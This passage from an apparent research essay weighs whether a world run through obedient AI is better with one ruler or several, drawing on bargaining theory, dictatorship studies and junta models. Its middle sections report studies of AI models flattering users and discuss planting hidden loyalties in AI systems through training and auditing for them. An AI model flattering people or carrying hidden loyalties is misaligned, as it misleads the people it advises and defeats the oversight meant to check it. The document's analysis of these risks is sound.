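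A majority might also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this danger to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, such laws may ban the best things money can buy.

### People with nothing to offer

In bargaining theory, people who can neither offer nor withhold anything get no share. Most of humanity would be in that position after AI had taken over their work and made rebellion hopeless. Several rulers could reach a deal that was ideal by their own standards and still leave everyone else with nothing. Other people would benefit only if at least one ruler cared about them.

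Rulers whose own wants are easy to satisfy might give a lot to other people once those wants are met, even if they care about them only a little. Giving each of eight billion people a star would use less than a trillionth of the stars in the galaxies that humanity could affect. But a ruler who would always rather keep another star for themselves would not do this.

Having several rulers makes it more likely that at least one cares about everyone else. If 30% of potential rulers would protect the rest of humanity, a lone ruler would do so 30% of the time, while a group of five independent rulers would include at least one such person 83% of the time. The figure falls to about 41% if there is an 80% chance that all five share the same values. One caring ruler may be enough to secure that protection if the others are merely indifferent. In the case of digital minds, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue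 that if treating them well takes very few resources, a minority who care about them can offer the majority something in return for doing so.

Trade between rulers could make powerless people much better off under shared rule, but it could also make them useful as hostages. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating animals might start eating meat just to be paid to stop. A ruler could similarly mistreat the people under their control, then offer to treat them better in exchange for concessions from another ruler who cares about them.

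Rulers could also trade away other people's interests. One might let another impose a religion on half of humanity in return for a few thousand galaxies, and both would consider the exchange an improvement. Ord accepts that moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who take no part in it, but he thinks this harm would be very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded enough. That condition would not hold if only five people had anything to trade.

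## Advice, dissent and checks among equals

Rulers who share power can argue with one another as well as trade, and each may be able to stop the others from acting. A lone ruler could still consult a superintelligence about every decision, so it matters what a second ruler could add that such an adviser could not.

Suppose a ruler wants to ban a religion because it seems to make its followers miserable. Someone could show that the followers are happier than most people, argue that people should be free to choose a faith even if it makes them miserable, or block the ban. A superintelligent adviser would correct the ruler's facts better than any human colleague. It could also challenge the ruler's values for as long as the ruler was willing to listen. But it could block a decision only if the ruler couldn't override or retrain it, whereas a fellow ruler with a veto can refuse to agree.

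### How rulers lose honest advice

Dictators often make disastrous decisions that well-informed subordinates could have warned them against. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains this with a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad advice reinforce each other.

In their model, a ruler faces an opponent and doesn't know whether the regime is vulnerable. A safe policy always keeps the ruler in power but requires a sacrifice. A risky policy avoids that sacrifice, but the ruler loses power if the regime is vulnerable. To help choose between them, the ruler appoints an adviser. The adviser's competence is the chance of judging correctly whether the regime is vulnerable, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%. The opponent may reward an adviser who tells a vulnerable ruler that all is well. If the ruler survives anyway, the ruler punishes the adviser for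 lying.

Able advisers are more dangerous to the ruler because they can be surer that a betrayal will work. Let *q* be the chance that the regime is vulnerable, *θ* the adviser's competence, *w* the wage for loyalty and *π* the punishment for betrayal. An adviser who sees signs of vulnerability will lie if the opponent's reward is greater than

w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

As *θ* approaches 1, everything after the first *w* goes to zero, so a perfectly informed adviser will lie for any reward larger than the wage.

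The table compares two advisers in an invented case. The regime is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9. The opponent's reward averages 10, with small rewards more common than large ones (an exponential distribution).

| | Adviser who is right 60% of the time | Adviser who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's confidence, after seeing signs of danger, that the danger is real | 27% | 83% |
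| Reward above which the adviser will lie | 27.7 | 3.1 |
| Chance that the ruler loses power | 9% | 15% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy | 41% | 6% |

The weaker adviser raises many false alarms, so the ruler often adopts a safe policy without needing it, but the ruler also loses power less often. On these figures, the ruler should choose the weaker adviser if staying in power is worth more than about 5.7 times what the ruler gives up by adopting the safe policy.

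Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. Executing a defeated opponent may give the ruler some time without a challenger, but whoever eventually defeats the ruler has a strong reason to execute them, since someone with that record would probably kill again after returning to power. With more to lose, the ruler appoints advisers who are more loyal but less able. These advisers also judge badly on matters where nobody is tempted to betray the ruler, which is how Egorov and Sonin explain disastrous wars.

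Fear alone can keep the cycle going. If rulers expect their successors to execute them whatever they do, they gain nothing by sparing an opponent. Under some conditions, though, the model has another stable outcome, in which winners spare losers, losing power is less dangerous, and rulers can risk appointing able advisers. Egorov and Sonin cite nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once.

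They argue that Russia followed the more repressive path. Over a quarter of a century, Vladimir Putin came to rely more on old acquaintances than on professional officials, and gave senior posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. By 2022 the people around Putin were poorly equipped to foresee what would happen if Russia invaded Ukraine.

The evidence for this account is largely anecdotal, and part of it doesn't fit the model well. Before the invasion, Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it, whereas rulers in the model always follow advice and go wrong by appointing people who cannot give good advice. A more able or more loyal adviser would not help a ruler who ignores good advice.

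### Advisers that cannot rebel

An AI adviser that reliably obeyed its ruler would have nothing to gain by siding with an opponent, so the ruler could safely use the most capable one. In the invented case above, a perfectly informed and perfectly loyal adviser would cut the chance of losing power to zero, and the ruler would accept the drawbacks of the safe policy only in the 20% of cases that required it. The ruler would no longer face the choice between loyalty and competence on which the whole theory depends.

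The trade-off between loyalty and competence could return if rulers were unsure whom their AI systems obeyed. A ruler who feared that someone had planted a hidden loyalty in the newest system might keep using an older and weaker one, much as dictators keep mediocre officials. Members of a ruling group would have more reason for this fear than a secure lone ruler, because any of them might gain by corrupting another's AI adviser. On this point, the theory implies that one secure ruler would do better than several who distrust one another. The group could make losing influence less dangerous by guaranteeing that a member who lost it would keep their life and enough resources to live well.

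Using several advisers would also help. Egorov and Sonin find that an adviser is less tempted to betray the ruler when the betrayal's success also depends on a second adviser, so a ruler with a council can risk appointing more competent people. Higher stakes still lower the council's competence. AI systems from separate developers could check one another in a similar way if nobody had tampered with all of them.

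The theory explains less about rulers who don't want the truth, since it assumes that rulers put up with bad advice to stay safe. A ruler with a perfectly loyal AI adviser could still tell it to be agreeable.

### How much AI models flatter people now

AI models already tend to agree with their users and praise them too much, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

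In another part of the study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a more critical one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more. In a related experiment, flattery was just as effective when people knew the advice came from an AI, and more effective on those who thought the adviser was objective. A ruler who regarded a superintelligence as the most objective adviser in history might be especially easy to mislead.

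Flattery can also affect how people see themselves and what they think is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to agreeable models. According to *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, other researchers found that flattering answers changed people's moral decisions even when the model described its reasoning as neutral.

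Newer models resist some kinds of pressure to agree but not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. When the user added "right?" to a statement, many recent models agreed less often than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user announced a settled choice and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Rulers often announce a decision before they ask for opinions. However, the test allowed only one-word answers about choices with no wrong option, so it doesn't show that the models would endorse an atrocity.

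Developers can reduce flattery through training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude, the company's AI model, flattered users in 9% of conversations where they asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and it was twice as high when users pushed back as when they didn't. After training on examples based on these conversations, a newer version flattered people about relationships half as often in a deliberately difficult test. An automatic grader, also a version of Claude, produced these figures.

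Users may not welcome such improvements. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or improve an email.

| Instructions to the model | Agreement with users' stated views | Accuracy when users argued back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

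People found the model that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they trusted it less than the model with no special instructions. But they didn't rate the openly flattering models any higher than the one with no special instructions, so they may not want ever more flattery. People changed their opinions about equally often whichever model they used.

A superintelligence might have none of these models' faults. But people may still tend to prefer an agreeable adviser, and a short instruction may still be enough to create one. A lone ruler could remove the limits set by a developer, which ordinary users have to accept.

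### Whether secure power makes people better

On LessWrong, Seth Herd and cousin_it disagree about what a ruler would do with an obedient superintelligence. Herd argues for optimism, starting from the premise that nearly everyone wishes other people at least slightly more good than ill. He thinks a slight preference would be enough, because a ruler with galaxies to spare could make everyone on Earth rich while giving up almost nothing.

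Cousin_it doubts that existing people would be the ones to benefit. A ruler who wanted company could create new beings who were more pleasing, or keep some people and discard the rest. Even a ruler who wanted to help might do terrible harm, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy or trying to remake everyone to fit an ideology.

Herd's second premise is that past rulers were cruel mostly because they were afraid, greedy for scarce resources or badly informed. Monarchs who lost power risked torture and death for themselves and their families. Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs most when facing financial ruin. A Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. A ruler with a superintelligence would be safe, would not need anyone's labour or land,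 and could check such a promise at once.

Cousin_it replies that people have usually fared worse under less accountable rulers, whatever the rulers' circumstances. King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo committed horrors. His character can't explain the difference, since he ruled both countries, but two other things could. Belgium's parliament and constitution limited him, whereas the Congo was his private possession. He also profited from forced labour in the Congo's rubber trade, and a ruler with robots would have no such motive. The example therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that a man capable of enormous cruelty behaved much better where others could restrain him.

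The next disagreement is over whether an AI adviser would flatter a ruler. Herd thinks that accidental flattery from a superintelligence is close to a contradiction, since a system that can outthink everyone must be very good at telling truth from fiction. A ruler who wanted flattery would have to order it, and remembering the order would make the flattery harder to believe. Cousin_it expects rulers to give that order, because they have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. A ruler with a yes-man AI could drift further from reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd accepts that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may therefore tell their AI to flatter them. Both therefore think that the ruler's choice would decide whether the advice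 was honest.

Herd also expects rulers to improve with time, writing that "secure power probably purifies". People's characters change more than we usually assume, and a ruler who felt safe could listen to criticism without treating it as a threat. After decades or centuries of this, someone who was only slightly kind at first might become very good.

A reader of the debate objects that a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need to improve morally, since people often improve because something goes wrong in their lives. The reader compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never faces a challenge unless they request one. The ruler could ask the AI for help in becoming a better person, but might first ask for a change that removed any wish to improve.

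Unlimited time therefore doesn't guarantee that a ruler will improve. Suppose that each year a ruler has a 1% chance of starting to question their values seriously, and a 2% chance of preventing this forever, perhaps by ordering the AI never to raise the subject. However long the ruler lives, the chance that they ever start is only one in three.

Herd answers that rulers don't need to change, because ordinary goodwill combined with great power and intelligence would produce good results. Ordinary goodwill may be enough to give everyone a comfortable life. But if value is linear in resources, a ruler with ordinary goodwill may be no better than an easygoer.

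Herd's last premise is that rivalry makes people worse, because competitors feel threatened and find reasons to believe whatever justifies their side. Herd therefore prefers one ruler to several who each have their own AI and might fight. Herd accepts that this argument applies much less to a small, cooperative group sharing one AI system.

### What rulers might learn from each other

Forethought argues that rulers would reflect better on their values if they had equals who disagreed with them. A dictator's companions would all depend on the dictator, so few of them would argue forcefully for different values. A fellow ruler would not have that reason to hold back. In its article on moral diversity, Forethought estimates that increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred would bring most of this benefit. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation,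 and it doesn't specify how much of the benefit two or five rulers would get.

The benefit depends on the rulers spending time with one another. If each spent time only with dependent friends and flattering AI systems, ten rulers would reflect no better than one. This would be less likely under joint control, where the rulers would have to settle questions together, than under separate control, where they might rarely need to meet. The rulers would also need to disagree with one another. Forethought expects officials from a single administration, or a dictator and a few close advisers, to have much the same problem as a lone ruler.

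A ruler with unusual values could also champion them, using AI to develop the strongest case and presenting it to the other rulers. Perhaps most people think that only conscious experience matters, but would recognise a quite different kind of good if somebody explained it well. People without power might have the same insight, but they could lack the AI labour to develop it, and the rulers might not take them seriously.

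Champions would be unnecessary if one ruler were what Forethought calls a *superreflector*, someone who has AI make the best case for every known system of values, invents millions of others and looks for insights in all of them. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a lone ruler has about a 1.4% chance of being a superreflector. Five independent rulers have a 6.6% chance of including at least one, and ten have a 12% chance. The group figures are closer to the chance that someone finds the insight than to the chance that the group acts on it, because the superreflector would still have to persuade the others.

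Argument among rulers could also make their values worse. A ruler could use a superintelligence to find whatever words would persuade a colleague, true or not. A lone ruler would face no such manipulation from an equal. Each ruler in a group would need advisers that could recognise manipulation, and would have to trust that the other rulers had not corrupted those advisers.

### Checks that could remain inside a ruling group

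A veto can stop a plan without changing anyone's mind. Suppose each ruler recognises a disastrous plan 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a good plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend greatly on how many rulers must agree.

| Who must agree | Chance that a disastrous plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A lone ruler | 40% | 90% |
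| Three of five rulers | 32% | 99% |
| All five rulers | 1% | 59% |

A group could require everyone's agreement for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as exterminating a population, and a majority for everything else. Requiring unanimity may delay a good plan, but good plans can usually wait. This protection depends on independent judgement. If all the members relied on the same AI adviser and always reached the same view, requiring unanimity would add no protection. Argentina's military junta shared power among several officers, yet it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, a decision Egorov and Sonin count among the disastrous mistakes of dictatorships.

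A veto is real only if the AI systems will not act without the consent of everyone who holds one. Rulers could secure this by dividing control, so that one person's approval was needed to command the robots, another's to run the factories and a third's to train new AI systems. Anyone trying to take over by bribery or threats would then have to sway several people instead of one. But whoever supervises training could give new AI systems hidden loyalties and use them to gain control of the robots and factories too, so training most needs oversight by several people. The group could also let any member halt an AI system but require several to restart it, though a member could abuse the power to halt.

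AI systems that refused unlawful orders could protect members of a ruling group from one another. A system could refuse one ruler's order to arrest the rest, even if the others did not know about it. A lone ruler could escape this check by changing the law or retraining the AI, but a group could require every member's consent for either change. However, this protection would extend only as far as the law did, and the AI would enforce cruel laws as reliably as good ones.

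Outside auditors could search AI systems for hidden loyalties and compare what the rulers ordered with what the systems did. They would need access that no single ruler could withdraw, and trustworthy AI tools of their own, because the systems might be too complex for people to examine unaided. An auditor who worked for a lone ruler could report the ruler's wrongdoing only to the ruler. In a group, another ruler might protect the auditor and act on the findings. But if all the rulers profited from an abuse, such as the exploitation of digital minds, the auditor would have no such ally.

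## What past autocracies show about personal and collective rule

If colleagues can block a ruler's worst plans, dictatorships in which they had that power should have a better record than those in which one person decided everything. Political scientists call the second kind *personalist regimes*. The leader of such a regime, like Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, personally controls appointments, policy and the security services. In a *collegial regime*, a party, junta or council can constrain or remove the leader. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, for example, replaced the country's president every six years.

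### How researchers tell the two apart

Idi Amin of Uganda and the presidents of Brazil from 1964 to 1985 were all army officers, but they held very different amounts of power. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, class Amin as a strongman, because he had many fellow officers murdered and rarely needed to bargain with the rest. They class Brazil's dictatorship as collegial, because its officers negotiated every few years over who would be the next president. In their view, the strongest sign that a junta shares power is that its officers can enforce term limits and manage the succession. Officers often insist that the leader retire from active duty, so he no longer controls their careers. Augusto Pinochet of Chile stayed on active duty for 16 years and used his control over promotions to make the army loyal to him.

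The same three political scientists have built two measures of personalism. One classifies whole regimes as personalist, military, dominant-party or monarchic. The other scores each leader every year, so it can detect a leader gaining power within the same regime. The score combines eight indicators. According to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, they include whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and appointments to high office, has created a paramilitary group, appoints people only for their loyalty, and has purged the army. Others concern the leader's hold over the ruling party.

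Measures of personalism agree poorly with one another. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared six of them and found that most pairs had a correlation of only about 0.2 among autocracies, where 1 is perfect agreement. By contrast, eight lists of which countries were autocracies had correlations between 0.73 and 0.92. The six measures agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but disagree about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs, and even about China under Mao Zedong.

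Poor measurement could hide a real difference between personalist regimes and other autocracies. Suppose half of all autocracies are personalist, and two measures each classify 72% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. The correlation between the measures would be about 0.2, and the gap estimated with either one would be only 44% of the true gap. But the measures may also disagree because they capture different things, since a leader can hold many offices and still need the army's consent.

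### Economic growth

In 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, income grew by an average of 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in collegial autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over 50 years, one extra percentage point of growth makes a country 64% richer. Growth also varied much more from year to year and country to country in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

Personalist countries may have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to their rulers, so Blattman and colleagues estimated how a country's income changed when its type of regime changed. Their model controls for permanent differences between countries, worldwide shocks in a given year, and each country's income over the previous four years, since regimes often change during a recession. The table shows the resulting estimates of income per person in personalist autocracies relative to collegial ones. The ranges are calculated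 from the paper's standard errors.

| Measure of personalism | Difference in income | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's hold on offices, and freedom from party and army | −0.99% | −1.66% to −0.32% |
| No branch of government with an effective veto | −0.86% | −1.47% to −0.24% |
| Regime category (Geddes and colleagues) | −0.64% | −1.49% to +0.22% |
| No institutional constraints on the leader | +0.06% | −0.48% to +0.60% |
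| Score for personal control (Geddes and colleagues) | +0.12% | −0.54% to +0.78% |
| Weak courts, legislature and other legal checks | +0.23% | −0.54% to +1.00% |

Two of the six measures show a clear penalty of nearly 1% of income in the first year. This penalty would grow over time because each year's income depends partly on the last. A third measure also suggests a penalty but is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The other three show no penalty, including the score for personal control, which comes closest to measuring how far one person rules alone.

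Blattman and colleagues conclude that if autocracies grow more slowly than democracies at all, the personalist ones account for the difference. Collegial autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies on any of the measures.

Some results favour personal rule. When Blattman and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven other sets of income data, autocracies with weak legal checks did significantly better than other autocracies in three of them. Preliminary work with another measure, covering 1967 to 2015, found faster growth in autocracies after leaders tightened their personal control. However, Blattman and colleagues' estimate of the penalty for personal rule based on regime categories was larger with the alternative income data, and usually significant.

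The reasons for the penalty also depend on the measure. By the first measure in the table, personalist autocracies had less private investment and more unrest. Their chance of riots in a given year was about nine percentage points higher than in collegial autocracies, and the average chance for all countries was 25%. By the second measure, they had fewer children in school, more child deaths and more civil war. Neither measure showed a consistent difference in inflation, trade or market reforms.

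### Starting wars

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has argued that what matters for war is whether regime insiders can punish a leader for a failed one. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she tested this on conflicts between states, and she extended the work in a 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Weeks sorts dictatorships by whether insiders can remove the leader, and by whether the people in charge are civilians or officers:

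| | Insiders can remove the leader | Nobody can remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein |
| Officers | Junta, such as Argentina in 1982 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin |

After the Second World War, bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than machines or democracies to threaten or use force against other countries. Machines were no more likely to do so than democracies, while juntas fell in between. Over a longer period that included the 1920s and 1930s, bosses and strongmen were also more likely to lose the wars they fought, but they were far more likely to stay in office after losing.

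Reviewers raised several doubts about Weeks's book in Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*. Hein Goemans objects that Weeks counts every pair of countries in every year as a separate observation. A dictator who rules for 20 years, paired with 150 other countries, then adds 3,000 observations, which can make the results look more certain than they are. Goemans also points out that a regime's type stays the same for years, so it cannot explain why the regime went to war in one year and not another. Alex Weisiger suggests that communist ideology might account for some of what Weeks attributes to elite restraint.

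Insiders can also push a leader into war. Goemans argues that Leopoldo Galtieri, who headed Argentina's junta in 1982, invaded the Falkland Islands partly because he feared his colleagues. The navy commander, Jorge Anaya, had backed Galtieri's rise on condition that he act on the islands. Galtieri had good reason to worry about a coup. Of the 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, 38% lost it irregularly, and three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death. Alexander Downes adds that civilian governments may behave more aggressively when they answer to a powerful army, citing Imperial Japan.

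Geddes and colleagues describe work by Brian Lai and Dan Slater, who found that military dictators who shared formal powers with civilians were as belligerent as those who did not. Weeks did find a difference when a dictator's colleagues were fellow officers. The obvious explanation is that officers had troops, unlike civilians, who had only votes.

### Repression and mass killing

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) report in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that dictatorships became more repressive as their leaders gained personal power. They measured personalism with a graded score instead of two categories. If that score counts army purges, as the eight-indicator score does, part of the link is true by definition, because a purge is itself a form of repression.

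Juntas have a poor record too. In another study that Geddes and colleagues review, Christian Davenport found that military and dominant-party regimes restricted civil liberties less than personalist ones. But only dominant-party regimes committed less torture, execution, imprisonment and disappearance, while military regimes were as bad as other autocracies. Hanne Fjelde found that civil war was also less common under dominant parties than under juntas, personalist dictators or monarchs, which differed little from one another. If the number of people at the top were what mattered, juntas should have done better.

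Mass killings and great famines are too rare for statistics to show much about whether personal or collective rule makes them more likely, and they have happened under both. Stalin, Hitler and Mao each dominated their governments, and their regimes caused many of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century. But a party committee led by three men, Talaat, Enver and Djemal, ruled the Ottoman Empire when the Armenian genocide began in 1915. In Rwanda in 1994, a group of officers and politicians organised the murder of at least half a million people after the president's death had left no dominant leader. The members of each group agreed on who their enemies were, so sharing power did not protect the victims.

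### China under Mao and after him

China allows a closer comparison than most countries because the same party ruled before and after Mao's death in 1976. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to catch up with richer countries within a few years. Officials forced peasants into huge communes, moved workers from the fields to small steel furnaces, and competed to report impossibly large harvests. The state collected grain as if the reports were true and kept exporting it while villagers starved.

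Mao did have colleagues who could see what was happening, and on paper a standing committee of seven men led the party. In July 1959, during a meeting at Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign. Mao had the letter copied for everyone present and treated it as an attack. He threatened to go to the countryside and raise a new army if the existing one followed Peng. The other leaders sided with Mao, Peng lost his post, and a purge of supposed sympathisers discouraged officials from reporting bad news. The famine grew worse in 1960. Most estimates of total deaths are between 15 million and 45 million.

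Egorov and Sonin count the Great Leap among the disasters that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent. The officials at Lushan might have had a chance if they had acted together, but each risked sharing Peng's fate if the others stayed silent. Some of them helped reverse the policy after 1960. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a conference of 7,000 officials in 1962 that human error had caused much of the damage. Mao turned on Liu in the Cultural Revolution, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

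Within a month of Mao's death, his colleagues arrested his widow and three of her allies. Deng Xiaoping had become the most powerful leader by the end of 1978, but some other party elders, such as Chen Yun, were able to slow his market reforms. The new leaders let families farm their own plots, and the grain harvest rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984. China has not had a famine since. Losing a political struggle also became less dangerous. When the elders forced out the party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, in 1987, he kept his seat on the Politburo.

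The same collective leadership invaded Vietnam in 1979 and enforced a one-child policy with compulsory abortions and sterilisations. In June 1989 it sent the army against protesters in Beijing, which killed at least several hundred people. Zhao Ziyang, then general secretary, had opposed martial law and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city and the party imprisoned him, but other commanders obeyed.

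China's leaders caused nothing on the scale of the famine after they began to share power, but much else had also changed. The new leaders had lived through the famine and knew why the Great Leap had failed. Mao had purged Deng twice, so Deng had personal reasons to dislike one-man rule. Deng also often had the final word, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing Mao with a more practical ruler rather than from sharing power.

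### Why the comparison may not carry over to AI

Geddes and colleagues explain that personalist strongmen tend to emerge where ethnic or personal rivalries split the army. The same rivalries could cause riots, civil war and slow growth whoever was in charge. Blattman and colleagues' method removes the effect of rivalries that stay constant, but not of those that worsen just as a leader takes over.

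The kind of person who becomes a personalist ruler may matter as much as the lack of colleagues. Weeks argues that personalist regimes tend to select leaders who are by character more willing to use force. If that explained the whole difference in wars, giving the same leader four similar colleagues would change little.

More fundamentally, some of this research does not compare one ruler with a few. Blattman and colleagues define personalism as power concentrated in an "individual ruler or small elite", so either one person or five people ruling the world with AI would count as personalist. The growth penalty they find may come from the difference between narrow and broad ruling groups, in which case it gives no reason to prefer five rulers to one. The measures developed by Geddes and colleagues fit the question better, because they assess whether other members of the regime can restrain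 one man. Neither measure showed a clear growth penalty in the main analysis.

Collegial regimes also rested on far more people than those at the top. The Chinese Communist Party had more than 35 million members in 1977, and its senior leaders had followers throughout the army, the ministries and the provinces. A Politburo member could resist the leader because many others might join in. If five people ruled through obedient AI, each would have only the rights and machines that the AI systems recognised as theirs.

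The evidence is therefore more useful for explaining why colleagues restrain a leader than for predicting how much better five rulers would be than one. Some of those reasons would disappear once AI replaced workers and soldiers, but others might remain.

**Need for revenue.** Past rulers needed people to work, invest and pay tax. Blattman and colleagues suggest that parties and legislatures encourage investment by making it harder for the leader to seize property, and that leaders with a narrow base favour payments to supporters over schools and clinics. A single ruler or a group of five with an automated economy would need neither private investors nor educated workers. The main explanations for faster growth under collegial rule would then be of little use for predicting how the rulers would treat everyone else. The five might still need their property protected from one another, since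 a ruler who expected the others to seize a factory would have little reason to build it.

A reliable AI adviser could have told Mao how large the harvest really was, but this might not have changed his decision, since at Lushan he already had some of the bad news. Colleagues able to overrule him could still have made a difference.

Chin, Song and Wright (2023), in *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, note that elites in the army and government have ousted most dictators, while mass uprisings have occurred in less than 4% of the years of autocratic rule. Loyal AI forces could protect rulers from both. Five joint rulers could still remove one another if the AI systems obeyed a majority of them.

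That power could do harm as well as good. More than 90% of the personalist dictatorships that collapsed between 1946 and 2010 fell to force, compared with 43% of military regimes. Leaders who expect prison or death if they lose office may start wars to keep it. A secure lone ruler would have no such motive, but a member of an unstable group of five might be in Galtieri's position. A guarantee of safe retirement would reduce this danger. The leaders of the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1964, when they removed Khrushchev for his erratic decisions and gave him a pension.

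Weeks argues that an elite audience makes wars less frequent. That audience could be as small as five people, provided that they would lose from a failed war and could punish whoever started it. Five rulers who controlled their forces jointly might meet both conditions. If they divided the forces, each would resemble one of Weeks's bosses, with private forces and nobody at home to answer to. However, an audience restrains a leader only from doing what it dislikes. Officers in past dictatorships sometimes refused to fire on crowds because they sympathised with them or doubted that their soldiers would obey. Five rulers whose machines always obeyed would have only their own sympathy to stop them from firing, and the record of past juntas gives little reason to rely on it.

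## Whether shared rule shrinks to one ruler

Rulers can trade with one another, argue, and veto one another's plans only while more than one of them is left. The economist Gordon Tullock doubted that shared rule would last long, writing in *Autocracy* (1987) that "the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man". In his account, one member sooner or later tries to gain power over the rest. A member who succeeds rules alone. If the attempt fails, the others get rid of the plotter, and the group is smaller when the next member tries.

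Rome's Second Triumvirate shrank to one ruler. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus took power together in 43 BC. Octavian pushed Lepidus out seven years later, defeated Antony in 31 BC, and then ruled alone for more than 40 years. But Brazil's military officers shared power from 1964 to 1985, and no general kept it for himself. A theory of when shared rule shrinks to one ruler has to explain both cases.

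### Why three rulers can be safer than two

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) turns Tullock's reasoning into a mathematical model and finds that it holds for rulers who care little about the future, but not for patient ones. Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of soldiers. Members take turns proposing a new ruling group, and a proposal passes if current members with more than half of the group's total power vote for it. Removed members lose their vote, and the remaining members are free to remove someone else in the next round.

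In each round, a ruler's benefit is their share of the group's power:

(ruler's own power) / (total power of all current rulers)

Every ruler would therefore like to belong to as small a group as possible. Each change of rulers also leaves everyone slightly worse off. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures patience. It is the value of a benefit in the next round relative to the same benefit now.

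If rulers are patient enough, a group stays as it is unless some smaller group within it has more than half of the full group's power and would itself be stable. If several smaller groups qualify, the one with the least total power takes over. A single ruler is always stable, but a pair never is, because the stronger ruler can outvote the weaker (the model excludes exact ties).

Suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can remove the third, and both would gain at first.

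| Ruling group | Share of ruler 3 | Share of ruler 4 | Share of ruler 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 and 4 | 43% | 57% | – |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5% | – | 62.5% |
| 4 and 5 | – | 44% | 56% |

But whichever two rulers remained, the stronger would then remove the weaker. If ruler 4 proposes removing ruler 5, ruler 3 can expect 43% for one round and nothing afterwards, and so votes no. In each of the other two possible pairs, the weaker member has the same reason to refuse. All three stay in power, although none of them trusts the others and no law protects them. The result is the same if the losers can never return, for instance because the winners kill them.

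Impatient rulers behave as Tullock expected. Rulers 3 and 4 remove ruler 5 for the immediate gain, and ruler 4 then removes ruler 3 and rules alone, despite not being the strongest at the start. But this requires extreme impatience. With these powers, ruler 3 gains from the first betrayal only if it values the next round less than about 42% as much as the current one.

The same rule can be applied to larger groups whose members are almost equally powerful:

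| Rulers at the start | Rulers left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 25 | 15 |

A group of five rulers shrinks to three because any three can outvote the other two, and a group of three is stable. The three weakest remove the two strongest. A group of seven stays together because removing anyone would take at least four of them, and the remaining group of four, five or six would soon shrink to three. Some of those who voted for the first removal would therefore be removed next.

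Shrinking from five rulers to three lowers the score much less than shrinking to one. In the earlier case where a quarter of candidates are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals, five independent rulers score 48.4%, three score 43.75% and one scores 25%. If both types are rare, three rulers still score about three times as high as one.

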